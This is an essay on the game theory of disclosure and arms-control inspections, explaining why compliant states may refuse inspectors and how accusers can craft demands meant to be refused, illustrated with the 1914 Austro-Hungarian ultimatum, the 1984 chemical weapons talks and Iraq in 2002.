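Innocent parties may stay silent even when disclosure is free and they have the evidence. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) considers a person who can prove that their quality meets some standard. Quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The audience has a little information of its own, which gives it either a favourable or an unfavourable impression, and the probability of a favourable one equals the person's quality.

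If nobody discloses, the audience estimates quality at 2/3 when its impression is favourable and 1/3 when it is not. A person of quality q who stays silent therefore expects an estimate of 1/3 + q/3. Suppose the standard is 0.4 and the audience assumes that anyone who discloses meeting it has only just met it, so disclosure brings an estimate of 0.4. A person of quality 0.4 expects 0.47 from silence and the best person expects 0.67, so neither discloses. The best people have the most to lose by disclosing, which makes the audience's assumption reasonable. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium. In a variant where the audience is better at recognising the best people, another equilibrium is for people between 0.4 and 0.87 to disclose and those above 0.87 to stay silent.

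Harbaugh and To looked for this behaviour among economics faculty with doctorates at universities in one US state. At universities with doctoral programmes, 6 of 128 used a title such as "Dr" or "Professor" in their voicemail greeting, compared with 33 of 121 elsewhere. The pattern fits the theory, although local custom could also produce it.

A compliant state might reason the same way if it thinks foreign intelligence services already know it is clean. Volunteering for an easy inspection could suggest it was worried about what they thought. But this reasoning holds only when the standard is easy or the audience already has a favourable view. In the example, everyone who meets the standard discloses once the standard is above 0.5. A demanding inspection of a state that many already suspect meets neither condition, so false modesty is a poor excuse for refusing one. Compulsory inspections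 weaken the excuse further, because a party that complies with a general rule doesn't look anxious to prove anything.

### When the party does not know what its audience wants

The models so far assume that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Philip Bond and Yao Zeng drop this assumption in *Silence is Safest*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of their research. A politician deciding whether to release old tax returns may not know whether voters want to see a high income, which suggests success, or a low one, which would excuse a small tax bill.

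Suppose that a party's hidden number is 0, 0.5 or 1. Half of possible audiences reward high numbers and half reward low ones, and the party doesn't know which kind it faces. A party that discloses a 0 or a 1 receives either 0 or 1, depending on the audience. If parties with 0 and 1 both stay silent, each kind of audience expects 0.5 on average and gives a reward of 0.5. Silence brings the same average reward without the risk, so a party with 0 or 1 that dislikes risk will prefer it. A party with 0.5 loses nothing by disclosing.

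In this case, the audience can infer from silence that the party is at one of the extremes, but not which one. Bond and Zeng stress that uncertainty about the audience is not enough on its own to keep parties silent. If parties cared only about their average reward, they could still be ranked by how much they gained from disclosing, and the usual unraveling would follow. Bond and Zeng cite evidence that the top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and that schools in the middle are the most likely.

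This explanation fits an inspected party whose records would please one audience and anger another, such as a company answering to both investors and a regulator. It fits less well when one verifier has a single, published standard of compliance, because the party then knows what the verifier wants to see.

### Why pleading secrecy proves little

Guilty parties can give all these innocent explanations too. Suppose every refusing party in the secrecy example can add that its secrets are too valuable to reveal. Violators lose nothing by saying this, so they will say it as readily as compliant parties. The plea therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the verifier's belief stays at 25% in the lenient equilibrium. Bertomeu and colleagues build this problem into their theory by assuming that a company cannot prove its disclosure cost separately from the information it is withholding.

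A verifier would learn much more from a refusal if it could independently establish what the party's secret is worth. Suppose it knows that the secret is worth exactly d, and that violators have equally valuable secrets. If d is below 0.2, a compliant party would always disclose, so a refusal proves a violation. If d is above 1, a compliant party would always refuse, so the verifier learns nothing from a refusal. Between 0.2 and 1, what the verifier can infer again depends on what the parties expect.

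A party that proves it had a good reason to refuse disclosure can bring the probability of a violation back down to the verifier's initial estimate of 20%, but no lower, because a violator can have real secrets too.

Claims could become informative if making them required a sacrifice. Bertomeu and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which companies that cannot afford to prove their value publicly spend money instead, and investors infer the value from the amount. In the secrecy example, a compliant party that would lose a great deal by revealing its secret would have to sacrifice 1, the same amount it would lose if the verifier were certain it had violated, because violators would copy any smaller sacrifice. It would be cleared but no better off than if the verifier had found it guilty.

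Verifiers can sometimes test a party's claim that it is protecting a legitimate secret by looking at what it refuses to reveal. Smith cites Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), who found that managers on conference calls sometimes decline questions that ask for monetary amounts, locations or times, and who attributed this to protecting proprietary information. A party that refuses only the questions a rival would want answered is more believable than one that refuses every question. The test fails when a violator hides its breach alongside a genuine secret, because it can then refuse the same questions as a compliant party.

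## Why a compliant state may refuse inspectors

In the disclosure models, opening up causes a fixed loss, such as a trade secret passing to a rival. For a state facing inspectors, the loss depends largely on what an adversary does with the information, and the adversary may be deciding whether to attack. In game theorists' first models of arms inspections, however, the inspected party could not refuse.

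### The classic inspection game

Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or earth tremors that might be nuclear tests. If the inspector follows a predictable pattern, a violator cheats when no inspection is due, so the inspector has to choose partly at random which ones to examine.

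Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses ticket checks on Munich's public transport to show the basic structure. Suppose a fare is €3, the fine for travelling without a ticket is €60, and checking a passenger costs the operator €6. Each cell of the table gives the operator's gain or loss first and the passenger's second.

| | Passenger pays | Passenger does not pay |
|---|---|---|
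| Operator checks | −3, −3 | 54, −60 |
| Operator does not check | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

No cell is stable. If every passenger pays, the operator saves money by not checking, and if it never checks, passengers stop paying. Both sides therefore randomise, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. The operator checks 5% of passengers (the fare divided by the fine), so a passenger expects to lose €3 with or without a ticket. Passengers pay 90% of the time (one minus the cost of a check divided by the fine), so the fines just cover the cost of checking. In practice, Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines brought in only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors.

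In the arms-control version, a state weighs the gain from an undetected violation against the sanctions it would suffer if caught. If the gain is three times the loss from sanctions, inspectors must catch more than 75% of violations to deter it. False alarms make deterrence harder, because inspectors who expect compliance have no reason to run checks when any alarm would be false. Avenhaus shows that inspectors can still secure full compliance by committing in advance to inspect and announcing how readily they will raise an alarm.

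The survey *Inspection Games*, by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, covers other uses of such games in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. In the basic game, the inspected party chooses only whether to comply with the rules. A passenger cannot refuse to show a ticket and a state cannot refuse entry to inspectors, so the inspector learns only from what a check finds, not from a refusal.

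### Choosing how much to cooperate

Scott Helfstein's *Cooperation, Signals, and Sanctions* (Nonproliferation Review, 2009) models a state that chooses how far to cooperate with inspectors. In the model, even a compliant state gives up secrets or opportunities when an inspection is effective. In it, violators and compliant states behave differently only when violation is likely and punishment is moderate. Helfstein objected to the usual argument, which Rice made about Iraq, that compliant states welcome inspections and violators obstruct them, because it ignores how much states have varied in their behaviour.

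A much simpler game than Helfstein's illustrates why punishment has to be moderate. Suppose that any state that lets inspectors in loses secrets worth 1, and that inspectors catch half of the violators that let them in. A state that refuses receives the same punishment as one that inspectors catch. A compliant state cooperates if the punishment is greater than 1. A violator that cooperates loses 1 plus, on average, half the punishment, so it prefers to refuse as long as the punishment is less than 2. A refusal therefore proves a violation when the punishment is between 1 and 2. Below 1, both kinds of state refuse, and above 2, both cooperate.

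In the previous section's secrecy example, violators always refused, so the example left out the possibility that a violator accepts an inspection and hopes to avoid detection. If violators can take that gamble, a very severe punishment for refusing leaves the verifier with almost no refusals to interpret, and the verifier learns nothing from consent.

The likelihood of violation matters because it affects whether the verifier is willing to punish refusals. If violations are rare and every state refuses, punishing refusals would mostly hurt compliant states. If the verifier therefore doesn't punish them, compliant states have no incentive to reveal their secrets.

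Helfstein compared the model with historical cases, including Iraq, South Korea, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and South Africa, and found support for its predictions. Like Rice's examples, these cases are few and well known, so they cannot show how often compliant states refuse.

### A state without a bomb that refuses and is attacked

Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, assume that opening up does little harm to some states and great harm to others, and that outsiders cannot tell which states are which. A leader might lose face at home, for example, or legitimacy among allies. For a state in the second group, opening up is worse than an attack.

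The suspected state decides in secret whether to build a bomb. If it has not built one, it can prove this by opening its facilities. If it stays closed, its enemy consults an imperfect intelligence service and decides whether to attack. The enemy wants to destroy a bomb if there is one, but would regret attacking a state that had none. In the paper's numerical example, the outcomes have these values:

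| Outcome | Value to the suspected state | Value to its enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, no attack | 1 | 0 |
| No bomb, no attack | 0.15 | 1 |
| No bomb, opens up at low cost | 0.135 | 1 |
| No bomb, attack | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Bomb, attack | 0 | 0.7 |

In the model, nine in ten states would lose a lot by letting inspectors in, and the enemy's intelligence is right 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 states, the 100 that would lose little build no bomb and let inspectors in. The other 900 refuse, and 738 of them build a bomb while 162 do not. The enemy always attacks when its intelligence reports a bomb, and still attacks 37.5% of the time when it reports none.

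The enemy sometimes attacks even after intelligence reports that a state has no bomb, because the report leaves too much doubt. Intelligence wrongly clears about 148 of the states with bombs and correctly clears about 130 of those without, so a state that refuses inspection and receives a clean report still has a 53% chance of having a bomb. At that probability, the enemy does equally well by attacking or holding back. It can't always hold back, because every high-cost state would then build a bomb, nor can it always attack, because then none of them would.

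About 49 of the 130 correctly cleared states are attacked anyway, because they refused inspection, even though they built no bomb and their enemy's intelligence correctly found none. The 32 states that intelligence wrongly accused are also attacked, so half of the 162 compliant states that refuse inspection are attacked.

In this example, refusal is fairly weak evidence that a state has a bomb. It raises the probability from 74% to 82%, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, because 162 of the 262 states without bombs also refuse.

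More accurate intelligence can make a refusal even less informative. If intelligence is right 95% of the time and the other numbers stay the same, a state without a bomb has only about a 4% chance of being attacked if it refuses. That risk is too small to make opening up worthwhile, even for a state that would lose little by it, and every state refuses. A refusal is then no evidence that a state is building a bomb, even though only about 6% of states are. An accuser that claims to have excellent intelligence should therefore expect more compliant states to turn inspectors away.

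This argument assumes that some states would rather suffer an attack than admit inspectors. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that Saddam Hussein had this preference, partly because he expected his regime to survive any attack. The assumption is easier to accept for a limited air strike, the kind of attack they have in mind, than for an invasion that would remove the government.

### Deterrence by doubt

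Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, showed that a compliant state may refuse inspections even when they cost almost nothing. In their model, inspectors never make mistakes and reveal only whether the state is armed. A compliant state may still refuse because keeping its enemies unsure whether it is armed protects it, an effect known as "deterrence by doubt". The phrase comes from an Iraqi general's description of Saddam Hussein's policy.

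A small power decides whether to invest in advanced weapons, and the investment may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, after which a big power decides whether to attack. The big power's leader may be a dove, who never attacks; a hawk, who always does; or an opportunist, who attacks a weak country but not a well-armed one. The small power cannot tell which kind of leader it faces.

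The big power is also unsure why a small power wants weapons. Most small powers want them for defence, but a few, labelled "crazy" in the model, might share them with terrorists. Inspectors can count weapons but cannot detect intentions. An opportunistic big power that became convinced an armed country was the crazy type would attack it despite its weapons.

Unraveling requires some good news that everyone wants to prove. Here, proof of weakness invites an attack by opportunists, while proof of strength may make a country look dangerous. A small power may therefore prefer to say nothing, whether it is weak or strong.

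In an invented example that fits the model, 40 of 100 possible leaders of the big power are doves, 52 are opportunists and 8 are hawks. One small power in ten is the crazy type, and half of all weapons programmes succeed. With suitable costs, three equilibria are possible.

In the equilibrium with full disclosure, a refusal proves that the country is unarmed, which is the opposite of the usual inference. Every small power invests in weapons, and those that succeed invite inspectors to see them. Those that fail have nothing to show, so they refuse. The big power then attacks the countries that refuse, unless its leader is a dove.

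Under full ambiguity, no country admits inspectors, so a refusal reveals nothing. An unarmed country stays closed because opportunists would attack if they knew it was unarmed. An armed country stays closed because the big power would suspect that a country unexpectedly revealing weapons was the crazy type. This suspicion is reasonable because the crazy type gains the most from keeping its weapons and avoiding an attack, and so has the strongest motive to reveal them.

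Small powers have a stronger reason to arm in the full-disclosure equilibrium than in the full-ambiguity one. Under full disclosure, 60 of the 100 possible leaders would attack an unarmed country and only 8 would attack an armed one, so weapons are very valuable. Under full ambiguity, 50 leaders would attack whether or not the country is armed, because they cannot tell. Weapons then help the small power fight but do not prevent the attack, so fewer countries invest in them. The chance that a small power is armed is 50% under full disclosure and 30% under full ambiguity.

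In the remaining equilibrium, which Baliga and Sjöström call mixed inspections, the big power's leader speaks first. Hawks and doves have already decided what to do, so they don't need inspections. They send a conciliatory message because they want the small power not to arm. Some opportunists want to know whether the small power is armed, so they demand inspections.

| Big power's message | Who admits inspectors | What a refusal shows | Chance that the small power is armed |
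|---|---|---|---|
| Demands inspections | Armed countries only | The country is unarmed | 50% |
| Conciliatory | Nobody | Nothing | 30% |

The demand makes the small power more likely to arm, because the small power learns from it that the leader will attack if inspectors find nothing, and that inspections will soon end any protection it gets from doubt about its weapons. In this example, only 4 leaders in 100 would make the demand. If hawks were much more common, a conciliatory message would not reassure anyone and this equilibrium would disappear.

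Baliga and Sjöström find that the conventional case for inspections holds under certain conditions. If weapons are expensive enough, the small power will not build them even when it cannot hide its weakness, so the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. If weapons are very cheap, the small power will probably build them anyway, and opportunists prefer to know whether it has. If the big power would never attack an armed country, even one that seemed very dangerous, full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

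The argument also assumes that the big power cannot bind itself to leave an unarmed country alone. If it could credibly promise this, an unarmed country could safely admit inspectors and would have less reason to arm. The four governments accusing Iran want it to let inspectors back in, but two countries bombed Iran during the last period of inspections, and a promise from either would be hard to believe.

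### The reply that inspections usually do better

*Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) begins with the puzzle of why nearly all countries have given up doubt if it protects them so well. About 190 countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, and the big powers keep urging the few outside it to join.

Benson and Wen compare a game in which outsiders can see whether a country has armed with one in which they cannot. They also let the big power pay a country to give up its weapons, an option that Baliga and Sjöström left out. A "motivated" country wants nuclear weapons for their own sake, while a "normal" one would arm only for protection in a war. Benson and Wen divide the possible combinations of costs and benefits into six regions and find deterrence by doubt in only one.

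In that region, ambiguity works because the big power is only moderately worried and does not want to attack a normal country by mistake. Inspections would make it more willing to attack, because if it saw a country arming, it would think that country was probably motivated. Normal countries would then have more reason to arm in case it attacked them. This requires a country that gains from having weapons in a war but gains even more from having them in peacetime. Benson and Wen suggest that India may have been such a country before its 1998 nuclear test.

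In other cases, inspections make war less likely or leave the risk unchanged. They help most when the big power is very worried about a country that badly wants the bomb. Without inspections, the big power attacks because it expects the country to be arming, and the country arms because it expects an attack. If inspectors can show who has armed, the big power can limit its threat of attack to a country that has. If war would do enough harm to an armed country, neither a highly motivated country nor a less motivated one arms, and the big power has no reason to attack.

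Inspections also make it easier for the big power to buy a country off, since it can check that the country is keeping its side of the deal. Members of the treaty receive help with civilian nuclear technology. Benson and Wen cite research that found this help came to $114 million for 890 projects in 2010.

These results partly restore the case for suspecting countries that refuse inspections. A motivated country has a clear reason to resist, because it wants to keep its weapons and an inspection would raise the risk of attack. A normal country can gain from proving that it is unarmed, and often does. But neither game lets a country turn inspectors away, so the results don't show how often a normal one would. Counting regions does not settle the dispute either, because the six regions are not equally common in the world, and the countries that refuse inspections may well come from the unusual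 one.

Iraq fits neither account neatly. Benson and Wen call it an "impure" case because it belonged to the treaty and let inspectors in while trying to maintain some doubt. Their models cover a country that inspectors can see clearly and one that they cannot see at all, but not a country that admits inspectors and then obstructs them.

### What inspectors see besides weapons

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, inspectors learn only whether a country is armed, but real inspectors also see roads, guard posts and command bunkers. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that the access one side needs to check for violations may also help it attack.

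Verification can expose a compliant state's sensitive information. Spies among the inspectors may recruit sources, help organise a coup or identify targets for air strikes. Surveillance flights may reveal that an army is weaker than it looks. Even a written declaration may let readers infer things it does not mention.

Coe and Vaynman model two states that could avoid an arms race or a war by agreeing that one of them will not arm. A deal can work only if monitoring is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

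Suppose that inspections must have at least a 70% chance of detecting cheating to deter it, but that inspections with more than a 60% chance would reveal enough about the country to tempt its rival to attack. No level of access then satisfies both sides, and even a country that fully intends to comply will refuse the access its rival needs. If the country can move its other secrets elsewhere, so that inspections with up to an 80% chance of detection are safe, any level between 70% and 80% will work.

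In the model, a compliant state refuses inspectors because it cannot trust the other side with what inspections would reveal beyond its compliance. If inspections revealed only violations, the two sides could always make a deal, however strongly one of them was tempted to cheat. The inspected state would accept monitoring as thorough as necessary because the deal would leave it better off, so distrust alone does not explain its refusal.

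This explanation is easier to check than a general appeal to secrecy because it depends on things outsiders can partly observe. Inspectors need less access to verify a ban on producing nuclear material than a ban on turning it into bombs, because production happens at a few large plants, while bomb-making is small, quick and easy to hide at any of many military bases. A refusal to open a civilian enrichment plant is therefore harder to excuse than a refusal to open a base. The excuse is also weaker in a country with a free press and privately owned plants, where outsiders already know much of what inspectors would see.

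Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed to verify broad arms limits because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which rivals could count through ordinary espionage. Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict between openness and security in Iraq and the Cold War. The arms races they examine account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the problem has arisen in important cases, but not that it caused every failure to reach a deal.

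Iran's position in 2026 shows why a security excuse for refusing inspectors can be hard to dismiss. If inspectors located Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, the countries that bombed Iran would also learn where to strike next. Iran would therefore have a reason to refuse whether it had left the uranium untouched or was preparing to build a bomb, which makes the refusal weaker evidence of which it was doing.

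### Why better verification can leave more doubt

Better technology may not remove these difficulties. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, showed that a verifier who finds suspicious evidence can be less sure of a violation with a better system than with a worse one. O'Neill was responding to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to be as unambiguous as possible.

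In O'Neill's example, a test's result is either "guilty" or "innocent". The inspected party knows how good the test is, and only that party knows how much it would gain from cheating.

| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Reports "guilty" after a violation | 30% | 76% |
| Reports "guilty" without a violation | 20% | 10% |
| Probability that the party cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of a violation after "guilty" | 63% | 50% |
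| Probability of a violation after "innocent" | 50% | 3% |

The improved test is better in both respects, and its "guilty" report has a likelihood ratio of 7.6 instead of 1.5. But it also deters most cheating, so the verifier is much less suspicious to begin with. After a "guilty" report, the verifier therefore puts the probability that the state cheated at only 50%, although it is much better off overall with the improved test.

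If a cheating state is three times as likely to refuse inspection as a compliant one, a refusal raises a 53% chance of cheating to 77%. If better verification has already reduced the chance of cheating to 12%, a refusal raises it to only 28%. A refusal under a strong inspection system can therefore be less alarming than one under a weak system, provided that the strong system deters violations even among parties that might refuse.

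O'Neill also gives an example in which a better test slightly increases cheating, from 12.5% to 14.3%. The new test produces fewer false alarms, and the verifier responds by accusing more cautiously. The inspected party expects this and cheats a little more. Both sides still prefer the new test. O'Neill concludes that a verification system should aim to deter violations and avoid false accusations, and that easier decisions for the verifier are a poor measure of the system's quality.

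### What divides the models

In every model that includes refusal, at least some compliant states have a good reason to refuse. An outsider cannot tell what a refusal means from the state's behaviour alone in any of these models, because the state's reasons depend on what it expects the other side to do next. The models differ mainly in what happens to a state that has proved it is unarmed.

In the model by Jelnov and colleagues, the enemy wants to attack only if there is a bomb, so a compliant state is safe and refuses inspectors only because opening up has some other drawback. In the model by Baliga and Sjöström, opportunists attack a state because it is unarmed. Either model can explain why an unarmed state refuses, but the remedies differ. Less intrusive inspections or a face-saving arrangement could persuade the first state to open up. The second would need protection from attack, and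 better inspections would not help.

Whether a compliant state has reason to refuse inspectors depends largely on the accuser. The state has little reason to fear proving its weakness to a government that has asked only for disarmament and has left other disarmed states alone, but it has strong reason to fear this if the government also wants to overthrow its regime. Outsiders interpreting a refusal therefore need to examine the accuser's record as well as the refusing state's.

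The models also differ on whether the demand for inspections affects the number of violators. Coe and Vaynman expect adequate monitoring to deter arming if both sides can accept it. Baliga and Sjöström expect a demand to encourage arming when an unarmed state has no other protection. In that case, a prior probability of violation based on the state's behavior before the demand will be too low, even if the refusal itself reveals nothing.

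## The case that some demands are made to be refused

The accuser usually decides what to ask for, and it may want to be refused. A government looking for grounds to punish a rival gains from a refusal, because the punishment then looks deserved. A government that wants to avoid an agreement also gains, because it can escape blame when the talks fail. Either government can provoke a refusal by asking for more than even a compliant party would give.

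Groseclose and McCarty (2000), in *The Politics of Blame*, modelled this tactic in American politics. In their model, Congress sends the president a bill while voters, who don't know how extreme the president is, watch for a veto. Congress and the president know each other's preferences, and there are compromises that both would prefer to the existing law. Congress still sometimes writes a bill it knows the president will veto, to make the president look extreme. In data from 1956 to 1992, the president's approval fell by about two percentage points after the veto of a major bill. This suggests that audiences hold refusals against the party that refuses, but it isn't evidence that Congress wrote those bills to provoke a veto.

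### What the accuser gains

The secrecy example, where C is the most a compliant party can lose by disclosing, shows roughly what the accuser gains. When the demand is modest (a C of 0.5), only violators refuse, which is the best possible result for an accuser that wants the truth. But an accuser that wants a refusal gets one only 20% of the time.

Suppose the accuser widens the demand, perhaps from one factory to every military base, and C rises to 2. Most compliant parties (89%) now refuse too, so the accuser gets a refusal 91% of the time, but the probability of a violation given a refusal is only about 22%. An audience that mistakes the demand for a modest one puts that probability at 100%, and the accuser benefits from the overestimate.

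These figures assume that the parties expect an informed verifier to judge them. If the parties foresee the audience's mistake, refusing harms them more, and only half of the compliant parties still refuse, which makes the correct probability 33%. The other half disclose their secrets to avoid a false conviction. An accuser that also wants those secrets, for example as a list of targets, therefore benefits whether a party refuses or discloses.

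The tactic fails if the audience can see how burdensome the demand would be to meet. Nobody blames a party for refusing an outrageous demand. The accuser therefore needs a demand that is burdensome to meet but looks reasonable to the audience.

An audience that knows the accuser wanted a refusal should work out how many compliant parties would refuse the actual demand, which returns its belief to 22%. More often, the audience only suspects this motive. Suppose the inspected party can tell the modest demand from the excessive one, but the audience cannot. The table gives the audience's equilibrium belief for different degrees of suspicion about the accuser.

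| Chance that the accuser chose the excessive demand | Probability of violation after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 25% | 59% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 100% | 22% |

Even slight suspicion that a demand was made to be refused has a large effect, and it hurts sincere accusers too. When the audience thinks the two demands are equally likely, refusing carries so small a penalty that 45% of compliant parties refuse even the modest one.

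In this example violators refuse both demands, so an accuser that was sure of a party's guilt would not need to inflate its request. An inflated demand is therefore evidence that the accuser doubts its own charge, but only weak evidence, because inspectors looking for hidden weapons do need wide access. What officials wrote in private is better evidence of their motive than the demand.

### Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia

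Austria-Hungary's ministers met on 7 July 1914, nine days after a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne, in Sarajevo. The *Protokoll des zu Wien am 7. Juli 1914 abgehaltenen Ministerrates* (1914) records that everyone except the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, thought a purely diplomatic victory would be worthless, even if it humiliated Serbia. They wanted demands so far-reaching that they could expect Serbia to reject them, which would open the way to war. Tisza had argued for demands that were hard but possible to meet. He now accepted very hard ones, provided that the intention to make them unacceptable wasn't clearly recognisable. Otherwise, he said, Austria-Hungary would have an untenable legal basis for declaring war.

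Three days later Tschirschky, the German ambassador in Vienna, reported a conversation with the foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold. According to his report (Tschirschky, 1914, *Germany and the Ultimatum*), Berchtold thought that making demands before attacking would put Serbia in the wrong, spare Austria-Hungary the condemnation a surprise attack would bring, and make it easier for Romania and Britain to stay neutral. He would find it "very disagreeable" if Serbia accepted everything, and he was considering demands that it could not possibly accept.

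Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia on the evening of 23 July. It contained ten demands, and the text in Milestone Documents' *Austro-Hungarian Ultimatum to Serbia and the Serbian Reply* gives Serbia until six o'clock on 25 July to answer. Sass (2014), in *This Is the European War!*, singles out two demands that no sovereign government could accept: that Austro-Hungarian officials take part in Serbia's investigation of the murder, and that they help suppress subversion on Serbian soil.

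Combining ten demands made a refusal even more likely. If a compliant government had a 90% chance of accepting each demand independently, it would accept all ten only 35% of the time. Austria-Hungary had already decided to treat anything less than full acceptance as a refusal. A German report reproduced in *Kaiser Wilhelm on Austria's Ultimatum, July 1914* (1914) said that Austria-Hungary would mobilise unless Serbia accepted every condition without reservations.

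Historians disagree about how unreasonable the demands were. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations (2014) cites Christopher Clark's point that they fell far short of what NATO demanded of Serbia in 1999. Clark also thinks Serbia's reply conceded much less than it seemed to, and calls it "a highly perfumed rejection". Others see the reply as a valiant effort to avoid war. Kaiser Wilhelm II, who had encouraged Austria-Hungary to send the ultimatum, thought the reply removed every reason for war, according to a companion essay. The historian Luigi Albertini, whom Vandenbroeck quotes, argued that without Russian promises of support Serbia would have accepted everything, with a reservation only about the joint inquiry. If so, some of Serbia's resistance came from having a strong ally, and an outsider could not treat that part as evidence about the murder.

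This argument is about how much Serbia would have lost by accepting the demands. Berchtold's intentions are much clearer, and they make the refusal weak evidence of Serbian guilt. It was not evidence of innocence either, since Serbian army officers had helped to arm the assassins and a joint inquiry might well have found something.

### "Anywhere, anytime" inspections

In April 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft treaty banning chemical weapons to the Conference on Disarmament, the 40-nation negotiating body in Geneva. The draft required each country to open all its military sites, and all sites its government owned or controlled, to international inspectors at short notice. In his speech (*Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting*, 1984), Bush argued that chemical weapons were so easy to hide that nothing less would work, and admitted that such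 openness "would come at a price". He also regretted that some critics had attributed the draft to "some simple political motivation" before seeing it.

The Soviet news agency Tass made that charge within days, saying that Washington knew Moscow would find the proposal unacceptable, in a report carried by a New Zealand newspaper, *U.S. plan magnifies checks* (Press, 1984). The same terms would have burdened the two sides very differently. The Soviet state owned every chemical plant in the country, so all of them would be open to inspection, while most American plants were privately owned and would be exempt.

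The evidence about American officials' intentions is mixed. In a secret directive, the White House's *U.S. Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons* (1984), President Reagan wrote that the inspections would deter violations by making detection more likely. He also ordered work on protecting sensitive American sites from inspectors, which would have been unnecessary if everyone had been counting on a Soviet refusal. But the directive also called for a strategy to continue the programme for new American chemical weapons until a ban took effect, and a stalled negotiation would help to justify that programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987) reported that some officials had championed the inspection demands "in full confidence" that Moscow would refuse. Both accounts can be true, because officials in one government can back the same proposal for different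 reasons.

For three years Moscow behaved as those officials expected. In 1986 its negotiators were still arguing that compliance with inspection requests should be "entirely voluntary". In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stall on Chemical Arms, U.S. Aides Say*, Douglas Feith, the Pentagon official monitoring the talks, drew the usual inference that the Soviets seemed to believe it was "their sovereign right to cheat".

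In August 1987 the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections with no right of refusal. The Federation of American Scientists described intense debate in the American military and intelligence communities, which now had to consider foreign inspectors at their own secret sites, and asked whether the United States could accept the Soviet agreement. It could do so only in part, and by 1991 the Bush administration was calling its earlier "anywhere, any time" proposal unrealistic, according to *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* (Spring, 1992), an attack on the finished treaty.

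The American retreat is good evidence that even a country intending to comply would have found the original demand very hard to accept, so Feith read too much into the Soviet refusal. His suspicion had some basis, since the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 ban on biological weapons, as Spring points out and Russia later acknowledged in general terms. But those violations continued after Moscow had agreed to open its chemical sites, so neither the refusal nor the acceptance was a good guide to whether it kept its agreements. The Federation of American Scientists thought Moscow's change of position probably reflected a wider change in Soviet policy on military secrecy.

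### A British ultimatum for Iraq

British officials wrote a secret paper for ministers, which the official Iraq Inquiry dates to 19 July 2002, about the conditions for military action in Iraq. PBS News Hour's *Cabinet Office Document* (2005) reproduces most of the text. Prime Minister Tony Blair had told President Bush in April that Britain would support an invasion to change the regime under certain conditions. One was that the two governments had first exhausted the options for eliminating Iraq's weapons through UN inspectors. The officials advised that regime change was not in itself a lawful reason for war and considered an ultimatum about inspectors instead. They thought it "just possible" to word one that Saddam Hussein would reject and that other countries would not regard as unreasonable, which was much the same condition Tisza had set in 1914.

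The officials may have been designing a pretext. They asked ministers to agree on creating the conditions necessary to justify military action, and gave an ultimatum as an example. Their timetable also left Iraq little time to clear itself. Inspectors would need at least six months to set up their monitoring system, so even with immediate access they would barely have finished setting it up by January 2003. The officials judged that a campaign would have to begin by then or wait until the autumn. Four days after the paper, the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told colleagues that the case for war was thin and that they should work up a plan for an ultimatum.

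On the other reading, the officials were predicting Saddam's behaviour and asking for nothing improper. They expected him to reject the terms because he was unwilling to give inspectors the free access the UN already required. They also thought he was more likely to let inspectors in under military pressure and then obstruct them. An ultimatum also fits Blair's condition, since nobody can exhaust the option of inspections without demanding them.

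Both readings have some truth in them. A sincere verifier might have made the demand, but its drafters wanted a refusal for its legal effect, so an audience that had seen the paper should have given a refusal somewhat less weight. Iraq instead readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and the dispute moved to whether it was cooperating fully. That standard is more useful to an accuser than a demand for entry, because the accuser can keep its own view of what full cooperation means, whereas everyone can see whether inspectors have got in.

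### When compliance brings no relief

A party may also refuse a modest demand if it expects to be punished anyway. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this problem the assurance dilemma. A threat works only if the target believes that giving in will spare it, but the steps that make a threat more believable also tend to undermine that belief. Sanctions are more frightening when a legislature has written them into law and many countries have joined in, but then no single leader can promise to lift them. By different counts, American threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, and Pauly thinks that targets' doubts about being spared are an important and neglected reason.

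Some threats are insincere from the start. Pauly notes that a government already set on war may negotiate to hide its preparations or shift the blame, so the target must consider that its answer may make no difference. A sincere accuser can create the same doubt by tying one punishment to several grievances or by depending on allies who want more than it does. The target may also worry that what it reveals will prompt new demands.

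In the secrecy example, if the demand is modest, with a C of 0.5, but only a quarter of the punishment depends on what the inspectors find, clearing its name is worth a quarter as much to a compliant party. This has the same effect as multiplying C by four, so a refusal provides only as much evidence as it did with the excessive demand. If none of the punishment depends on the inspection, every compliant party with anything to protect refuses, and the probability stays at 20%.

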